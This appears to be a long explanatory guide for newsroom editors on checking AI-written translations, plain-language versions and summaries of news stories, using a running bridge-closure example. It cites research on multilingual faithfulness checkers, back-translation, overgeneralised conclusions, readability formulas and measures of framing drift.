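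The other example is a Korean summary of a report about a man accused of manipulating a Wikipedia profile. The expert summary calls this an allegation, which he denies. When the model translated the article first, the summary stated that sanctions had followed "due to" the manipulation, as if it were certain. When the model summarised first, the summary described the man as "officially accused", which is stronger than the original. The direct route kept the accusation as a suspicion. All three summaries include his denial, so a check that looked only for the denial would have missed the changes in certainty, which also alter the framing.

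A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Ryu and colleagues also used a technique called the logit lens to see which word each layer would produce if the model stopped there. On the direct route, the signs of translating and of summarising both rose sharply in the same late layers, around layer 23 in the smaller Qwen model and layer 29 in the larger one. There was almost no sign of an English summary forming first, so the direct route appears to have no hidden English draft for an editor to inspect.

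Invented figures and dates also became probable in those late layers, while the probability of omitted ones stayed close to zero in every layer. The team then shifted the smaller Qwen model's internal state slightly towards its state when summarising in English. This raised consistency from 3.05 to 3.25 in Korean but lowered it from 1.34 to 1.19 in Georgian.

Larger models cope much better with small languages. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open models turn short lists of facts into sentences in Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language with about 25,000 speakers. A judge model gave the two models with over 100 billion parameters an average of 4.85 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 4.97 in English, but only 3.53 for fluency. The smallest models scored 1.43 for faithfulness. The task is easier than adapting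 news, since the models didn't have to choose which facts to include. But the results suggest that a clumsy text from a large model may well be accurate, and that editors shouldn't judge faithfulness by fluency.

### Checking a version that the editor cannot read

The first check should be whether the version is in the right language, which language-identification software can test without judging meaning. Palen-Michel and Lignos (2025), in *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages*, found that two older models, Mixtral and Llama 3, often answered in English when asked for another language. For Amharic, Georgian, Khmer, Lao and Burmese, English made up more than 30% of the output on average. Some of the English answers were apologies, and others were plausible summaries.

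After that, a newsroom can compare the version with the source in three ways.

A multilingual checker can compare the Spanish version directly with the English report, which avoids errors from an extra translation step. But this method hides gaps in the checker's Spanish. If the checker can't distinguish "puede no" ("might not") from "no puede" ("cannot"), it will accept either one, and an editor who reads only English can't tell.

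A newsroom can translate the version back into English, so that the editor can read it and the English checker still works. But the second translation may correct a mistake made in the first. Suppose the source says "may not be safe" and the Spanish says "no puede ser seguro" ("cannot be safe"). A model that has seen thousands of engineers' warnings might translate the Spanish as "may not be safe", since engineers usually say that. The English would then match the source, but Spanish readers would still get the wrong message.

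Kochelka and colleagues saw a related kind of repair when they gave models deliberately false facts. They told Llama 4 Scout to use only the supplied facts, which dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but the model wrote 1620, the true date. Such corrections were probably rare, because false inputs lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.05 points. Translation models may repair errors in news at a different rate, which a newsroom could measure by planting errors in a few versions and translating them back.

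Back-translation can also introduce errors that aren't in the version being checked. In the German sentence "die Brücke sei nicht sicher", the verb form "sei" marks reported speech. The sentence may come back as "the bridge is not safe", and the editor will wrongly conclude that the German version dropped the attribution to the engineers. It helps to use a different model for the back-translation, withhold the source from it, and ask for a literal rendering.

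A newsroom can check each version in its own language. For Spanish, it translates the list of essential facts once, a Spanish speaker corrects the translation, and a checker compares each Spanish version with that list. With four facts in 24 languages, people have 96 lines to read, however many versions the model writes. As with the English list, a single error, such as "no puede" in the Spanish E2, would distort every Spanish score. Scores also aren't comparable between languages, because a checker may be stricter in German than in Spanish.

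A sensible combination is to measure retention with the translated list and faithfulness by direct comparison with the source. Back-translation is then useful for showing an editor the sentences either check flagged.

### How well multilingual checkers work

Developers have built and tested most checkers in English. Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, measured how this affects other languages, and developed a training method called STEMF that needs no human labels. It works in four steps:

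1. A model writes a faithful summary of a document.
2. The model also rewrites the document so that its sentences contradict the original, and summarises the altered text. The result reads well but is false to the original.
3. The judge model in training gives a verdict and a reason for each sentence of both summaries. The system already knows which summary is false, so it keeps only the verdicts that are right.
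4. The developers train the judge on these verdicts and repeat the process.

The table shows balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, on AI-written answers that people had checked against Wikipedia articles.

| Language | MiniCheck 7B, trained on English | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 9B after STEMF | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.1% | 76.3% | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| French | 66.1% | 72.1% | 74.3% | 75.6% |
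| German | 71.5% | 67.9% | 70.6% | 76.1% |
| Hindi | 73.0% | 69.1% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Spanish | 73.2% | 73.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% |

MiniCheck was 13 points worse in French than in English, so a newsroom can't assume that an accuracy figure from one language holds in another. The STEMF version of Gemma performed nearly as well as a model eight times its size, and beat it in Hindi, although it was trained only on English examples. Across several models, training only on English improved accuracy by an average of 7.8 points, compared with 6.2 for mixtures of languages and 4.4 for Hindi alone. Alfano and colleagues suggest that models may represent faithfulness in a way that doesn't depend on the language. They advise choosing a model that is already fluent in the languages it will check.

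The team also translated everything into English before checking. This made the verdicts less accurate in nine of twelve tests with German, Spanish and French, by up to 5.4 points. In Hindi it improved accuracy for all four models, by 0.7 to 4.1 points, probably because they were weak in Hindi. Translation is therefore most useful where the checker is weak in the language but a decent translation system is available.

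These tests compared texts within one language, but a checker of the Marfield versions would have to compare an English report with a Spanish text. It could be less accurate at this, and an editor would need labelled English-Spanish pairs to find out.

Chinese shows a similar drop. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind FActScore, built a test set called MSumBench from 150 English documents of six kinds, including news, and their Chinese translations. Bilingual reviewers corrected any sentence that a model had flagged as badly translated. Eight systems wrote summaries in the language of the document, and both people and four judge models scored them. The table shows how closely the judge models' scores for faithfulness and completeness correlated with the human scores,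 with 1 being perfect agreement.

| Judge model | Faithfulness, English | Faithfulness, Chinese | Completeness, English | Completeness, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

All four judges were less reliable on faithfulness in Chinese, and the summaries were less faithful too. For the three commercial models, the average share of faithful sentences fell from 87% in English to 80% in Chinese. With more errors and weaker detection, a steady score from the judge could hide a real decline. In the Chinese news summaries, the models also covered counter-arguments much less fully than the main topic. In a Chinese version of the Marfield report, the traders' objection (E3) would therefore need closer checking than the closing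 date.

Casola, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, tried to improve judge models without retraining them. They computed the average difference between a model's internal states for English sentences and for their translations, using 500 sentence pairs per language. They then shifted the model's internal states along that direction while it scored summaries in German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. The gains were consistent but small. For example, one model's average correlation with human ratings in Russian rose from 0.28 to 0.29.

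The starting point was also low. Aya Expanse 8B, the best of the judges that the team simply asked for a score, had correlations with human ratings of 0.21 to 0.25 across the five languages. Those figures average six qualities, including grammar and conciseness, so its correlation for faithfulness alone could be higher or lower. COMET, a small model for rating translations, did better, at 0.25 to 0.38, but it compares each summary with one written by a person, which a publisher with thousands of AI-written versions won't have. German had the lowest scores with most methods, despite the resources available for it.

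Newer and larger judge models agree more closely with human raters. Kochelka and colleagues rated 540 sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian by hand and compared their ratings with those of several judge models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Claude Opus 5 reached 0.78, Kimi K3 0.71 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.56. On 108 further sentences, Claude and Kimi scored about the same, but DeepSeek fell to 0.35. The team had used DeepSeek to tune the judges' instructions on the first set, which probably inflated its score on that set.

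### Speakers who don't use English

Stories that draw on people who speak several languages also involve translation, from the speakers' languages into the story's. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) studied this with 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates held in 2005 and 2006. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, summarised every debate in English, once from the original languages and once from the Parliament's official English translation.

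To measure how fairly each summary treated each speaker, the team had another model extract everything the summary attributed to that person. They then compared the extracted text with the original speech using an embedding-based score. If the summary ignored the speaker or credited the speech to somebody else, the extraction contained little to match against the speech. Three experts checked a sample of the extractions and judged 96% of them accurate.

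Results were worse for speakers of less-resourced languages. The team used the number of Wikipedia articles in a language as a rough guide to its resources. To their surprise, results were also worse for these speakers when the models worked from official English translations. One explanation they offer is that the Parliament often translates through an intermediate language, so detail may be lost before the text reaches the model.

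The measure itself could produce the same result. In both set-ups, the score compares English text with a speech in its original language. If the embedding model represents that language poorly, the score will be low however good the summary is, and official translations won't help. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their embedding model is weak for such languages and that they had few speeches in them. The size of the penalty is therefore uncertain, but it is still a reason to check quotations from these speakers.

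Speaking order mattered more than language. Models tended to neglect people who spoke in the middle of a debate. Telling them to give every speaker equal attention made no difference. Summarising each speech separately before combining the summaries helped considerably, but did not remove the language penalty. Most models also covered left-of-centre parties more fully than others. For a news story with many voices, an editor could use the team's method and check what each version attributes to each person quoted in the source.

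### The EBU and BBC audit

The broadest test of AI and news across languages is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), for which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with 22 media organisations in 18 countries and 14 languages. Journalists assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news, not whether versions of one story were consistent. The study followed an earlier one by the BBC.

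According to the EBU, 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. That was more than double the share of any other assistant. The assistants had improved somewhat since the BBC's study.

The audit measured how well assistants answer questions, so its figures are not error rates for rewriting. An assistant answering a question has to find its own sources, and it can choose an old article or credit the wrong outlet. A model translating the Marfield report into Spanish can't make those mistakes, although it can still make others, such as writing "seis semanas". The audit is a better guide to what happens when readers ask a chatbot about the bridge themselves. It also tested assistants from 2025, which newer models have since replaced.

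*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page from the German international broadcaster DW, reports that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. A further round could also give every assistant the same article and ask for a version in each of the 14 languages.

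## Versions for easier reading

The editors in Marfield can read the plain-English version, yet it contains the story's most alarming mistake, "the bridge is unsafe". A model that simplifies a report has to change most of its wording, and each change can alter a fact. It may also have to explain things the reporter assumed readers knew, so a good plain-English version often contains statements that are not in the source.

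### What simplifying does to a fact

Simplifying usually combines four operations.

| Operation | Harmless change | Harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting sentences | "The bridge closes on 4 May. It stays closed for six months." | "Traders are worried. Shops could lose a fifth of their takings." (The estimate is no longer the traders'.) |
| Using commoner words | "closes" becomes "shuts" | "corroded" becomes "collapsed" |
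| Adding definitions | "Corroded means eaten away by rust." | "A crossing is a place to walk over a road." (The report means a temporary bridge.) |
| Removing detail | The £2.4 million goes | "for lorries over 7.5 tonnes" goes |

Specialist terms are the hardest part. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which teams rewrote medical abstracts for the public. The contest ran in 2023 and 2024 at TREC, an American conference that sets shared tests for text-processing systems. The organisers identified five ways to handle a hard term. A writer can replace "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack", explain "duodenum", generalise "nucleic acid amplification test" to "lab test", add an example such as Parkinson's to "neurodegenerative diseases", or omit the term. Each has its own risk. For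 instance, if a study excluded people with Parkinson's, adding that example would make the sentence false.

### Insertion, deletion and substitution

Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, sorted simplification errors into three categories. An insertion puts in information that the original sentence lacks, a deletion leaves information out, and a substitution alters it. Annotators score every pair of sentences in all three categories: 0 for no change or a trivial one, 1 for a real change that preserves the main idea, and 2 for a change that loses it. (A score of −1 marks gibberish.)

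In the Marfield story, "Engineers say the bridge may not be safe for lorries over 7.5 tonnes" became "The bridge is unsafe". This scores 2 for deletion, because leaving out the lorries makes the warning apply to everybody. Devaraj and colleagues give the same score to a simplified licence that dropped the words "in the Modified Version" and so seemed to permit what the original ruled out. Changing "may not be safe" to "is unsafe" is a substitution, which one annotator might score 1 and another 2. Annotator agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.20 for substitutions, compared with 0.64 for deletions.

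The insertion score is 0, but "The bridge is unsafe" is still an addition. The model produced it by deleting words and stating the rest more strongly, so a check for new material alone would miss it.

Devaraj and colleagues applied their scheme to human simplifications as well as AI ones, including a set from Newsela, where professionals rewrite news stories at four reading levels. At the simplest level, 42.9% of the sentence pairs tested had a deletion of severity 2 and another 40.8% had one of severity 1. Severe insertions occurred in 11.1% of pairs and severe substitutions in 0.8%. In one pair, the simplified version omitted a creative director's quotation about costs and kept only the statement that the company had projects in China and Asia.

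The 42.9% figure overstates what Newsela's readers missed, because a program matched the sentences and an idea cut from one sentence may appear in the next. Comparing the whole version with a list of essential facts avoids this. Still, developers trained simplification models on pairs like these, which taught the models to delete. Devaraj and colleagues tested models that are now long out of date, but their three categories are still a convenient way to describe an error.

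### Conclusions that grow broader

Removing a qualification usually makes a claim broader, which matters most in news about research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of these things:

- It described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
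- It put a result in the present tense, so that coffee "does not" raise the number of extra heartbeats, when the study had found that it "did not".
- It recommended an action.

One original conclusion was that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's version described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, and omitted the dose, the period and the comparison with a placebo.

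The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts did.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Subtracting the original 20 gives the paper's headline range of 26% to 73% for Llama 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The Claude models stayed closest to the source, and their differences from the abstracts were not statistically significant. Overall, telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. More specific instructions helped a little in the newsroom test by Yu and colleagues. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the wording is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad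 conclusion by 76%.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. If 30% of the human summaries had one, for example, about 68% of the AI summaries would, which is just over twice as many rather than nearly five times. The experts were writing for other experts, and a journalist or press officer might have generalised more.

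A broader conclusion can still be true, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader conclusions. Readers often want to know what a result means now, and a newspaper that adopted the study's rules unchanged would flag many ordinary present-tense sentences.

Judge models may also favor generalizations. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated general, unquantified statements about research more highly than laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 preferred such statements for science reporting, while the people surveyed disliked them. A judge model with that preference could approve a conclusion that a scientist would reject.

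The problem persists in newer models. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that read many sources and write a report. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched for limits and counter-evidence. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, where 3 or more meant it was materially stronger than the evidence.

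Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of the conclusions from the two GPT-5.6 systems reached that score, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, 46% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates do not apply to news, because combining many sources is a different task from simplifying one, and the test is strict because an agent searches for counter-evidence. But they show that Claude's advantage in the earlier study does not hold for every task.

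### True explanations that the source lacks

Suppose the editors correct the plain-English version so that the source supports all five of its claims. The model then adds three true explanations: corroded means eaten away by rust, a tonne is 1,000 kilograms, and 7.5 tonnes is about the weight of a large removal lorry. A checker that has only the Marfield report marks all three as unsupported, and faithfulness falls from 1.0 to 5/8, or 0.63, which is lower than the 0.80 for the version that called the bridge unsafe. Three invented explanations would also give 0.63, so the score doesn't show whether the added explanations are true.

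Explanations of this kind are common. In *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025), annotators with biomedical training labeled 2,740 sentences from 200 plain-language summaries that medical researchers had written of their own work. They classed 44% of the sentences as added explanations, and 66% of those could not be checked against the abstract. A perfect checker that used only the abstract would therefore reject 29% of the sentences. The line between restating and explaining is also blurred, since agreement between the annotators was only 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

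**A checker can also use outside references.** A tool by You and Guo first sorts each sentence of a summary into restatement or explanation. It then uses questions and answers to check every sentence against the abstract, and checks explanations against medical textbooks and a clinical reference work as well. With the abstract alone, its AUC (the chance that a true summary scores higher than a false one, where 50% is guessing) was 94.8% on restatements and 72.7% on explanations. Adding the other sources raised the AUC on explanations to 81.0%.

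Using a second reference can introduce errors, because the search can return irrelevant passages and the tool can put a sentence in the wrong class. Searching the references for every sentence, without sorting first, lowered the overall result from 96.4% to 93.2%. The false summaries were also artificial, since GPT-4o made them by altering true sentences. On a collection of AI-written summaries, the tool scored only 66.1%, although You and Guo attribute much of that to unreliable labels. An accurate reference can also fail to match the story. An encyclopedia can confirm what a removal lorry weighs, for example, but not whether the engineers meant loaded or empty lorries.

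**The newsroom can approve definitions in advance.** An editor writes "corroded: eaten away by rust" once, and the checker treats the glossary as part of the source. This takes little work for words that recur, and it gives every version the same explanation. It doesn't cover explanations specific to one story. People also disagree about which words need explaining. In the TREC contest, medical abstracts contained an average of 26 hard terms, but two annotators choosing them independently agreed only moderately (an F1 of 0.52). The glossary also has to say which sense of a word it defines, because words like "crossing" have more than one.

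**Explanations can carry labels.** A line such as "Background: 7.5 tonnes is about the weight of a large removal lorry" shows readers that the fact did not come from the report, and lets a program score it separately. But labels lengthen the text and interrupt people who already find reading hard. A labelled explanation can also still be false. If the model attaches the labels itself, somebody also has to check that it hasn't put a new claim about the story under "Background".

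A checker can combine the three methods by testing unlabelled claims against the source and labelled ones against the glossary, then looking up whatever remains in a reference work or sending it to an editor. It should report a separate count for each method, because a single faithfulness score would not distinguish definitions from invented claims.

### Detecting additions and stripping them out

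Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues, who organised a contest at CLEF, a European counterpart of TREC, tried a simpler rule. Their *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2* labelled a sentence "spurious" if a program could not match more than 10% of its words or word parts to the source. Some earlier contest entries had made claims with no basis in the source. One simplification of a paper on enlarging images said that the paper's methods were meant "to help people with mental health problems".

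But this rule also counts a true definition as spurious. "The bridge shuts on 4 May" might fail too, since "shuts" is one new word in six. "The bridge may not be safe" would pass if all its words occur in the source, even though it leaves out the lorries.

The best detector of spurious sentences reached an F1 of 0.99 with access to the source and 0.95 without it. About 90% of the test sentences were spurious, so a program that flagged every sentence would also score 0.95. The second result is therefore little evidence of skill. Identifying the type of error was much harder. On 2,659 human-labelled sentences, the best F1 was 0.30 for false or unfaithful information and 0.37 for a group that includes over-generalisation and lost content. CLEF set the task of identifying and avoiding hallucination again in 2026.

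Teams could also try to prevent additions. Marturi and Elwazzan (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches*, had Llama 3.3 revise each simplified text until the source supported all of it. On 37 medical abstracts, the proportion of added words fell from 0.31 to 0.23, but the reading level rose from grade 9.6 to grade 12.7. Removing everything that the source lacks also removes helpful definitions, which probably explains part of the rise. In another team's pair of entries, the grounded version had slightly more additions (0.13 against 0.09) and a slightly lower reading level. That team's ungrounded version had stayed very close to the source's wording, so there was little to remove.

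### Must a simpler version be less accurate?

The TREC contest offers the best evidence, because experts in science writing judged the results. In 2023 they scored the accuracy of rewrites of three key sentences from each of 40 abstracts. The organisers' own system, which had a language model rewrite one sentence at a time with the abstract as context, scored 97.7 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with an average of 96.2 for four sets of human rewrites. The human rewrites scored higher on simplicity, at 93.6 to 91.5.

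Ondov and colleagues note that the most fluent systems were generally also rated highly factual. But a fluent sentence isn't necessarily simple, since it can be full of jargon, and by 2023 the judges gave 98% of the outputs full marks for fluency. The 2024 round, in which judges scored 19 entries on all 400 abstracts, is more informative about simplicity.

| Entry in 2024 | Accuracy | Completeness | Simplicity | Brevity |
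|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 97.7 | 94.7 | 48.8 | 69.1 |
| Simplest | 93.1 | 81.2 | 92.3 | 87.6 |
| Least accurate | 74.4 | 77.3 | 70.4 | 59.0 |
| Least simple | 84.2 | 71.3 | 45.0 | 41.8 |

Across all 19 entries, accuracy and simplicity had practically no correlation (about 0.06), so the results don't show a general trade-off between them. The most accurate entry was the second least simple, but the least simple entry was also among the least accurate.

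Among the good systems, simpler versions mainly lost completeness. The simplest entry trailed the most accurate one by less than five points on accuracy, but by more than 13 on completeness. When teams only had to replace or explain single terms, the text became longer instead. One entry scored 95.6 for accuracy and 98.5 for simplicity, but 59.0 for brevity. So a plain-English version can be accurate if it has room for its explanations. A fixed length limit forces the model to drop something, so retention is the score to check.

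In the newsroom evidence, the Less Complex rewrites in TailorMadeTimes kept as many core facts as any other style, and Yu and colleagues found no consistent difference between versions for language learners and other versions.

Even in the TREC contest, where systems rewrote one sentence at a time, Ondov and colleagues found occasional long and convincing fabrications. These can mislead individual readers despite an average score of 95.

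*Making Knowledge Accessible* (Githinji, Melliou and colleagues, 2025) compares simplifications by Mistral-Small 3 and Qwen 2.5, two mid-sized open models, with human simplifications of 750 medical abstracts. On BERTScore, which uses embeddings to measure similarity in meaning to the original, Mistral's texts matched the human ones at 0.91, and Qwen's scored 0.89. Readability and similarity were only weakly related for both models. The study didn't check the simplified texts for factual errors, and similarity scores are a poor substitute, so it can't show which model was more accurate.

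### Why a readability formula can't detect a lost "may"

Githinji and colleagues also show how much depends on the choice of formula. On the Flesch-Kincaid grade, both models wrote more simply than people did (11.5 for Qwen and 11.8 for Mistral, against 12.7). On the Dale-Chall score, people were well ahead, at 9.4 against more than 12 for either model. Dale-Chall relies on a list of 3,000 words familiar to American nine- and ten-year-olds, while Flesch-Kincaid, which dates from 1975 and was meant for US Navy personnel, counts syllables:

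Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers say the bridge may not be safe for heavy lorries. | 11 | 15 | 4.8 |
| Engineers say the bridge will not be safe for heavy lorries. | 11 | 15 | 4.8 |
| The bridge is unsafe. | 4 | 5 | 0.7 |
| The bridge is safe. | 4 | 4 | −2.2 |

Replacing "may" with "will" leaves the reading grade unchanged, because both words have one syllable. Leaving out the engineers and the lorries improves it by four grades, so the most dangerous of the four sentences gets the best score. Adjusting the numbers in the formula would not help, because it uses only the new text, and detecting a lost qualification requires comparing that text with the original. You and Guo's data show the same limit, with almost identical average grades for added explanations (12.5) and restatements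 (12.4).

SARI, a standard score for simplification, compares a system's output with the source and rewards it for keeping, adding and deleting the same words as human simplifiers did. Devaraj and colleagues found that it was a poor indicator of factual errors. In the first round at TREC, the system that experts liked best ranked fifth of seven on SARI.

Counting the cautious words in the source and the version is a more direct check. *SciZoom* (2026) counted words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" in machine-learning abstracts and found that they fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into wide use. For a single news story, a drop in the count is an easily computed signal that an editor should look at the sentence concerned. The count doesn't show which claim a "may" belongs to. The program also has to distinguish capital letters, or it will count the month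 in "4 May" as a cautious word and the engineers' warning will seem to have survived.

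## Measuring a change in framing

The editors in Marfield could put either of these headlines on their report:

- "Mill Road bridge to close for £2.4 million repair, with ambulance access kept"
- "Shops could lose a fifth of takings in six-month bridge closure, traders say"

The report supports every claim in both headlines, and the second keeps the traders and the word "could". But people who see only the first will probably picture a town looking after its bridge, and people who see only the second, a town hurting its shops. Even two full-length versions could each contain all seven facts, score 1.0 for faithfulness and retention, and still leave these two impressions if one opened with the repair and the other with the losses.

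### What a frame does

Many studies of framing still use the definition that the American communication scholar Robert Entman gave in *Framing* (1993). He defined framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A writer can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a frame need not do all four.

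| | "£2.4 million repair" | "A fifth of takings" |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A bridge needs mending | Shops will lose money |
| Cause | Wear and tear | The closure |
| Judgement | The town is acting responsibly | The traders are paying for it |
| Remedy | The repair | Help for shops, or a shorter closure |

Neither headline states most of this. Readers infer it from the facts the headline includes, so a checker that goes through the claims one by one has nothing to mark as wrong.

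A writer can make a fact salient by placing it early, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol, and can hide another by leaving it out. Entman's main example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Of those told that the first programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble. Of those told that 400 people would die under it, which is the same outcome, 22% did. A rewrite of the Marfield report could change the framing in the same way by saying that shops could keep four-fifths of their takings instead of saying that they could lose a fifth.

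Entman criticised researchers who simply add up a text's positive and negative words, because a word in the headline has more influence than one in the last paragraph. A text's frame also may not affect its readers. For example, a Mill Road shopkeeper will notice the traders' estimate wherever it appears.

### Features that a checker can compare

Several features of the text contribute to a "reading of events", which nobody can measure directly. The examples below assume that the Marfield report names the council as the body that ordered the closure.

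| Feature | Example of a change | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Order of facts | The traders' losses move from the last paragraph to the first | The position of each fact in both texts |
| Who acts | "The bridge will close" becomes "The council will close the bridge" | The subjects of the main verbs |
| Evaluative words | "Six-month closure" becomes "gruelling six-month closure" | Words of praise, blame or alarm that the source lacks |
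| Certainty | "Could cost" becomes "will cost" | Cautious words attached to each claim |
| Cause and blame | "Corrosion closes bridge" becomes "Closure hits shops" | The causes and effects that each text links |
| Voices | The engineers' quotation goes and the traders' stays | The share of the text given to each speaker |
| Sentiment and stance | A calm report becomes an angry one, or starts to favour the traders | Labels for tone, and for attitude to each party |

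A change in certainty is usually also a factual error. For example, the Korean summary that stated an allegation as fact was both wrong and harsher on the accused man. Changes in order, grammatical subject or the space given to each speaker can leave every claim correct, so they need a separate check.

Order is easy to measure. Take every pair of facts that both texts contain and count the pairs that appear in the opposite order:

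Order change = (pairs in opposite order) / (all shared pairs)

Suppose the source gives the date, the lorries, the ambulances and the traders in that order, and a version puts the traders first. Four facts make six pairs, and three of them have changed order, so the score is 0.5. The formula counts a swap at the bottom of the story the same as one at the top, so an editor should also check whether the opening fact has changed.

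For balance between viewpoints, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, had a program label each sentence of an article as for, against or neutral, and calculated the entropy of the labels:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of sentences with label *i*. The score is 0 if all the sentences have the same label and 1.58 if the three labels are equally common. Rewrites that a model had deliberately balanced scored 1.40 and 1.37, and deliberately one-sided ones scored 1.30 and 1.22. The balanced rewrites scored higher, as they should, but the gap is too small to conclude much about a single article from its score. Entropy also doesn't show which side dominates, because a text with 70% of its sentences for the closure and 10% against scores the same as the reverse.

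Sentiment and stance need separate labels. Sentiment is the emotional tone of a text, while stance is the attitude it expresses towards a particular person, group or proposal. A gloomy article about a protest can still support the protesters.

Researchers also sort texts by type of frame. *Framing Migration News with LLMs* (Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez, 2026) uses 14 standard categories, such as economic, political, and security and defence. These categories may be too coarse to find drift. Both Marfield headlines could count as economic, since one gives the cost of the repair and the other the cost to shops. The paper also cites surveys warning that automated methods often detect topics instead of frames.

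Models are fairly good at sorting text by frame. In *A systematic workflow for utilizing and evaluating large language models*, GPT-5 extracted quotations from news articles about a tax on animal-based foods and sorted them by frame. It found 75.2% of the items an expert had found, plus 50 others, of which 48% proved correct, so the expert had missed about two dozen. Its overall F1 was 79.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's was 79.0%.

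### Presence and drift

Measuring drift in framing requires rating both the original and the rewrite, because a label on one text shows only that a frame is present. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) rated 63,926 Chinese news headlines from level 1 (an objective description) to level 5 (several kinds of manipulation combined). Levels 4 and 5 made up 6.8% of headlines from the state news agency Xinhua, 10.1% from China News Service and 17.2% from the site Jingchu Net. If a headline is at level 4, a level 4 translation hasn't drifted, while a level 1 translation has drifted by three levels.

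A publisher should also count the shifts in each direction separately. If half the versions of a story are two levels more alarming than the source and half are two levels calmer, the average drift is zero.

*Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026) shows how hard it is to find and repair a slant without the source. A model made 540 slanted copies of 60 news articles by adding evaluative words, changing who appeared as the main actor, or reordering the facts. It recorded every edit and left the facts themselves unchanged. Three other models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-Plus and Kimi K2.6) then had to identify the slant in each copy and rewrite it neutrally, without seeing the original.

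The models' rewrites scored about 0.84 for keeping the facts, but they undid only 4.4% to 6.8% of the edits. Even when a model had correctly named the type and direction of the slant, it undid just 7.1%. Reordering was the hardest edit to undo, at 1.2% to 3.8%. The models also reported a slant in 17% (DeepSeek) to 75% (Kimi) of the articles that had none.

The test is harsh because a model can't determine which fact came first without the original. But a reader with a single version has the same problem, as does a judge model whose prompt contains only that version. A newsroom has the source and can compare the order of the facts.

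### Frame In, Frame Out

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) measured how often summaries contain a frame at all. It used 15,499 summaries of BBC articles, written by 27 systems. Most of the systems are now old, and they range from BART and T5 to GPT-4 and early Claude and Llama models. In one example, the human summary said a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a system's summary of the same article described a "growing scandal" over meat.

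Three OpenAI models labelled each summary "framed" or "not framed", and the majority label counted. An expert labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert in doubtful cases. Agreement between the majority labels and the expert labels was 0.616 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the models' "framed" labels and found a frame in 16.3% of the summaries the models labelled "not framed".

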